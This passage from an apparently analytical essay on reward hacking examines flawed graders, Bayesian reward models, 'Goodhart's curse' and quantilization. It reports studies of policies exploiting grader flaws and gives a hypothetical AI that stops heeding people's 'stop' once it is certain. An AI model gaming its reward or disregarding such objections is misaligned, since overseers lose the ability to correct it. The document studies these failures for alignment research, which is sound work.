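Such repairs can still be useful despite this objection. A developer only has to remove the flaws that a particular policy can find, and a weak policy may find few. But its successor may find flaws that the developer left in place. Evidence from actual training is also limited. Of the 58 studies in the review, only seven tested a defense against exploitable mistakes during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

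Occasional access to a correct grader avoids the need for a list. Egashira and colleagues alternated between a flawed grader and a correct one. Using the correct grader once every ten steps was mostly enough to restore learning where the flaw had caused a plateau, but they needed it every second step where the flaw had caused collapse. Even then, most policies kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct answers.

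## Whether a richer Bayesian model could cover systematic error

A defender of the statistical view can argue that a designer doesn't need to find a grader's flaw before correcting for it, though most repairs begin that way. If a reward model might overrate long answers, the designer can put a prior on the size of that bias and update it on the data.

Demski and Garrabrant grant that this deals with extremal Goodhart in principle, if the designer trusts the probability distribution to reflect the possible risks well enough. *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* goes further and argues that ordinary expected utility maximization can work fine as long as it accounts for all of our uncertainty and knowledge.

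That post begins with 1,005 things that people might care about. In a simplified version, people certainly care about five of them, and there is a 10 percent chance that they care about each of the other 1,000. An agent has 1,500 units of effort to spend, and the benefit from each thing that people care about is the square root of the effort spent on it. An agent that considers only the five known things spends 300 units on each, for a total benefit of about 87. A Bayesian agent spends 100 units on each of the five and 1 unit on each of the others, for an expected benefit of 50 + 100 = 150.

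The first agent spends nothing on the 1,000 uncertain things. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* discusses a theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that generalizes this result. If resources are limited and a proxy leaves out some features of the world, maximizing the proxy drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible value. The Bayesian avoids this by including those features, even without knowing which of them matter.

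But the reply depends on what exactly the designer knows about the errors, and knowing that the proxy may be wrong isn't enough. *All I know is Goodhart* considers an agent whose prior treats every possible error and its exact opposite as equally likely. The errors then cancel in the expectation, so the agent maximizes the proxy. In the effort example, the Bayesian plan differs from the naive one only because of diminishing returns. If benefits were proportional to effort, the best plan would again spend everything on the five known things.

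### When someone has named the bias

Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that reward hacking is a failure to distinguish correlation from causation, and that statisticians already have a principled remedy. In a small simulation illustrating this claim, a hidden variable, user engagement, makes answers both longer and better in content. People's preference for an answer is 2 × content plus noise, so length has no effect on it. The reward model receives the exact length but only a noisy measure of content.

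Ordinary regression gave length a weight of about 0.53 across 100 simulated datasets. A policy could therefore gain about 5.3 points by adding ten units of length without changing the content. Fokoué then partialled out length by removing the part of both the content measure and the preferences that length predicts. The weight on length fell to about zero, and padding no longer raised the score.

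The ordinary regression hadn't made a statistical error, though. Suppose content and length each equal engagement plus independent noise, and engagement and all the noise terms are normal with a variance of 1. With unlimited data, regression then gives

expected preference = 1.2 × measured content + 0.4 × length.

This is the correct posterior mean for ordinary answers, because the content measure is noisy and length provides some extra evidence about content. The posterior mean is therefore the best score to use in best-of-N. But in reinforcement learning, the policy can learn to add words only to increase the reward, and then the 0.4 is pure error.

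The same data also fit a case in which the content measure is perfect and people really do like length, with a weight of 0.4. No number of ordinary answers would distinguish the two cases. Fokoué's adjustment gives the right result because the example is built so that length has no effect, and the analyst uses that knowledge. In practice, that knowledge would have to come from another source. Fokoué suggests assigning response templates at random, so that format varies independently of content. The paper also acknowledges that analysts never fully know the causal structure in practice, and that the data then narrow an effect to a range, not a single value.

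Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, tried a prior that isn't specific to length. Their reward model describes each answer by a list of feature strengths, multiplies each strength by a weight that is the same for all answers, and adds up the results. Strengths and weights can't be negative, and their priors favor values near zero. A feature therefore gets a weight well above zero only if it explains enough of the preference data.

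They trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 40,000 comparisons and tested it on the hard part of RM-Bench, a set of comparisons in which the worse answer is deliberately longer and better formatted. The correlation between length and reward was 0.488 for an ordinary reward model and 0.123 for theirs. In a best-of-N test, the ordinary model showed overoptimization as selection grew stronger, while theirs kept tracking the gold reward.

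The new model did reduce a bias that nobody had specified in advance. But the ordinary model chose the better answer in only 33.6 percent of the hard comparisons, and Duan and colleagues report a gain of 2.7 points there, so the new model was still wrong in most of them. A prior that favors few features also doesn't separate a spurious feature from a real one if both predict the preferences well. In Fokoué's simulation, length does improve the prediction, so with enough data it would get weight under this prior too.

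Duan and colleagues also trained a policy against a larger version of their reward model. When two human experts compared its answers with the original policy's, they preferred the new policy's in 51 percent of comparisons and the original's in 31 percent. Duan and colleagues didn't compare the new policy with one trained against an ordinary reward model, so this result doesn't show how much the prior contributed. They leave multi-turn conversations, tool use and more adaptive forms of reward hacking to future work.

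### Two models that agree on every short answer

Suppose all the graded answers have at most 300 words, and their quality rises by 1 point per 100 words. Under model A, quality keeps rising at this rate. Under model B, it levels off at 300 words. Both models predict a quality of 3 for a 300-word answer, but for a 1,000-word answer A predicts 10 and B predicts 3.

Bayes' rule says that

odds of A after the data = odds of A before the data × (probability of the data under A / probability of the data under B).

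A and B make identical predictions for answers of up to 300 words, so the last factor is 1 for any number of such comparisons, and the odds stay where the designer set them.

If p is the prior probability of A, the expected quality of a 1,000-word answer is 3 + 7p. Suppose the alternative is a 300-word answer that contains something especially useful and is worth 5. Two designers with the same data can both reason correctly and choose different answers. A designer with p = 0.5 expects 6.5 from the long answer and chooses it, while one with p = 0.1 expects 3.7 from it and chooses the short one.

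The argument from probability doesn't rule out a bad result here, because it averages over the designer's hypotheses. With p = 0.5, the estimate for long answers is 3.5 too low if A is true and 3.5 too high if B is true. Only one of them is true, so if it's B, every long answer is 3.5 worse than estimated.

*AISC team report* argues that Bayesian reasoning can't fully beat Goodhart's law in practice, partly because the best-looking actions usually lie where designers have little data about the true value. The agent therefore always relies heavily on prior information about how reliable the proxy is, and the report adds that such priors are notoriously hard to specify.

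Collecting the missing data is a good statistical solution to the length example. If a careful rating of a 1,000-word answer has a standard deviation of 2, a single rating of 3 multiplies the odds of B over A by about 457. This is why labels on a policy's new answers are worth much more than extra labels on old ones.

The difficulty is knowing which labels to collect. Suppose there are twenty features like length, and each may or may not remain valuable beyond the range of the data. Twenty well-chosen labels might be enough if the features act separately. But if they can interact, there are more than a million combinations of extreme and ordinary levels, and optimization may reach a bad one before any labeler sees it.

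A designer has relevant knowledge even without labels, and a prior is the right place to put it. Most people would give B better odds than A because they have read long answers before. But someone has to think of length, or at least of a family of models that includes B. If quality actually falls after 500 words, a designer who considers only A and B has given that possibility zero prior probability, and no amount of data will raise it.

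One defense of the Bayesian approach, a reply to *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, also requires the true preferences to be among the hypotheses. It proposes a set of possible preferences so large that designers can be confident they have missed nothing. It claims that added uncertainty can make Goodhart's law less harmful, but leaves open whether it can solve the problem completely. A larger set is more likely to include the true preferences, but it also includes more hypotheses that agree on all the data and differ elsewhere, so the conclusions depend more on the prior.

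Demski and Garrabrant also question whether a prior can be trusted to judge proposals that have been optimized to look good to it. They think a person's judgment certainly couldn't be trusted under those conditions. If so, the problem would remain even for a system whose value judgments perfectly matched a person's.

### Learning more about the wrong target

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, made a related argument, which he called "Goodhart's curse". It uses three quantities. V is what people truly value. T is the formal target that designers give the AI, hoping it matches V. U is the AI's current estimate of T.

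An AI that simply maximizes U will favor options where U happens to be higher than V. Even if the AI applies the natural remedy, which is to treat U as an uncertain estimate of T and shrink it, an AI that searches widely will favor options for which the prior is too favorable or the estimated variance is too small.

Learning more about T reduces the estimation errors in U, but it doesn't narrow the gap between T and V. Yudkowsky expects learning to make things worse in some cases, because the AI's uncertainty about T had been keeping it away from options where T and V differ.

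For example, let T be the average rating that labelers would give an answer after reading it for two minutes, and let V be its true reward. Suppose an honest answer has a T of 6 and a V of 6, while a persuasive but wrong answer has a T of 8 and a V of 2. A cautious developer ranks answers by their estimated rating minus the uncertainty in that estimate.

| | Honest answer | Persuasive answer |
|---|---|---|
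| Early estimate of T | 6 ± 1 | 7 ± 4 |
| Early lower bound | 5 | 3 |
| Later estimate of T | 6 ± 0.1 | 8 ± 0.1 |
| Later lower bound | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| True reward | 6 | 2 |

At first the developer chooses the honest answer. After collecting many more ratings, the developer switches to the persuasive one, and true reward falls from 6 to 2, even though every estimate of T has improved.

A Bayesian could model V directly, treating each rating as true reward plus a bias that labelers share. But the ratings give information only about the sum. If true reward and bias are independent and normal across answers, with equal variances, then even perfect knowledge of T leaves the posterior mean of V halfway between the prior mean and T. This again shrinks every estimate by the same proportion, so the persuasive answer still ranks first. The ranking changes only if the model includes the fact that labelers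 overrate persuasive answers by, say, 5 points. That information can't come from the ratings, but it could come from checking a sample of answers against the facts.

Yudkowsky's own illustration is more extreme. A young AI is unsure what its formal definition of human values implies, so it treats people's objections as evidence and avoids harming a pet when someone protests. Later it settles the question by scanning a human brain. Under the flawed definition, the best outcome is giving people heroin, because that is what their brains most want. The AI is no longer uncertain about what the definition implies, so shouting "stop" doesn't change its estimate.

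Yudkowsky's argument is convincing about the direction in which search pushes, but it doesn't establish how far. If V and the score are jointly normal and positively correlated, choosing the highest score is still the best strategy, as in the earlier sections. The argument applies only if some options have a very high score and low V, and the search reaches them. How often a given policy can reach them is an empirical question. The small coding models in Zhang's experiment never increased their exploitation of weak tests, which suggests that some policies rarely can.

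### Risk aversion

One reply is that an AI doesn't need a correct prior if it is cautious enough about what it doesn't know. In the length example, a designer who can't choose between A and B could rank answers by their worst prediction. The long answer then scores 3 and loses to the short answer, which scores 5. The designer needs to know only that B is possible, not the value of p.

Caution saves 2 points if model B is true, but loses 5 if model A is true, since the long answer was then worth 10. If the models are equally likely, the cautious designer loses an average of 1.5 points per choice.

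The protection also covers only the hypotheses the designer included. A penalty based on ensemble disagreement has this weakness when the members share a bias. Similarly, Neth's version of the theorem about omitted features still holds when a risk-weighted value replaces each feature's expected value, so caution about the features the proxy counts doesn't protect the ones it leaves out.

A designer could try to make the uncertainty so broad that it always covers the gap between T and V. Yudkowsky sees two problems with this. If no evidence can reduce the uncertainty, then people's objections aren't evidence either, and the AI has no reason to respond to them. And an AI that is always cautious enough might never act. Its designers would then be tempted to switch off the caution in cases that look safe, and the search would exploit any mistake in how they defined those cases.

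The second problem may be less serious for a chatbot than for the very powerful AI that Yudkowsky has in mind. Instead of refusing to act, a cautious chatbot can give an ordinary answer, which is usually acceptable, though it then misses unusually good answers.

### Limited search

The other reply is to optimize less, as in quantilization, a proposal by Jessica Taylor that Demski and Garrabrant discuss. The designer specifies a trusted distribution of outputs, on which the proxy's average error is at most c. The system ranks outputs from this distribution by proxy reward, keeps the top fraction f, and picks one at random. No output becomes more than 1/f times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution, so the average overestimate is at most c/f. This bound holds for systematic errors as well as random ones, and the designer doesn't need to know where the errors are.

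The table shows this when proxy rewards have a standard normal distribution under the trusted distribution and c is 0.01.

| Fraction kept | Average proxy reward | Largest possible average overestimate | Guaranteed average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.1 | 1.65 |
| 2.5% | 2.34 | 0.4 | 1.94 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 10 | −6.63 |

A designer who wants the best guarantee would keep about 2.5 percent. If the proxy is accurate even for the highest scores, this choice earns about 1 point less than keeping 0.1 percent would.

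Demski and Garrabrant ask where the trusted distribution comes from and how to estimate c. For a language model, the starting policy is a natural choice of distribution. Best-of-N with a small N has a similar limit, since it makes no answer more than N times as likely. Estimating c is harder, because tests on ordinary answers can easily miss rare but very large errors. If c is really 0.05, the guarantee at 2.5 percent drops from 1.94 to 0.34. Demski and Garrabrant also warn that a designer who gradually lowers f will seem to get better results until the system fails, possibly without warning.

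Neth considers a simpler rule, "chill optimization", which is to stop when true utility begins to fall and then look for a better proxy. In one of Neth's examples, the true utility of a world is x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty. Limited resources require that 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and neither quantity can be negative. The highest total is about 6.64, with x and y equal. The proxy counts only x, and maximizing it fully gives a total of about 4.25, with no beauty left.

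Suppose the optimizer uses up spare resources before it takes any from beauty. Starting from x = y = 3, the total rises from 6 to about 6.58 before it begins to fall, so stopping there achieves most of the possible improvement. Starting from x = y = 1, the total rises from 2 to about 5.17, and stopping at that peak misses almost a third of the possible improvement. Both stopping points give a better result than fully maximizing the proxy.

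The rule doesn't require a prior over every way the proxy might fail, but it does require the designer to notice when true utility starts to drop. Neth points out that this is hard when true utility depends on things nobody can measure, and that the harm from optimization may be delayed, in which case the designer will stop too late.
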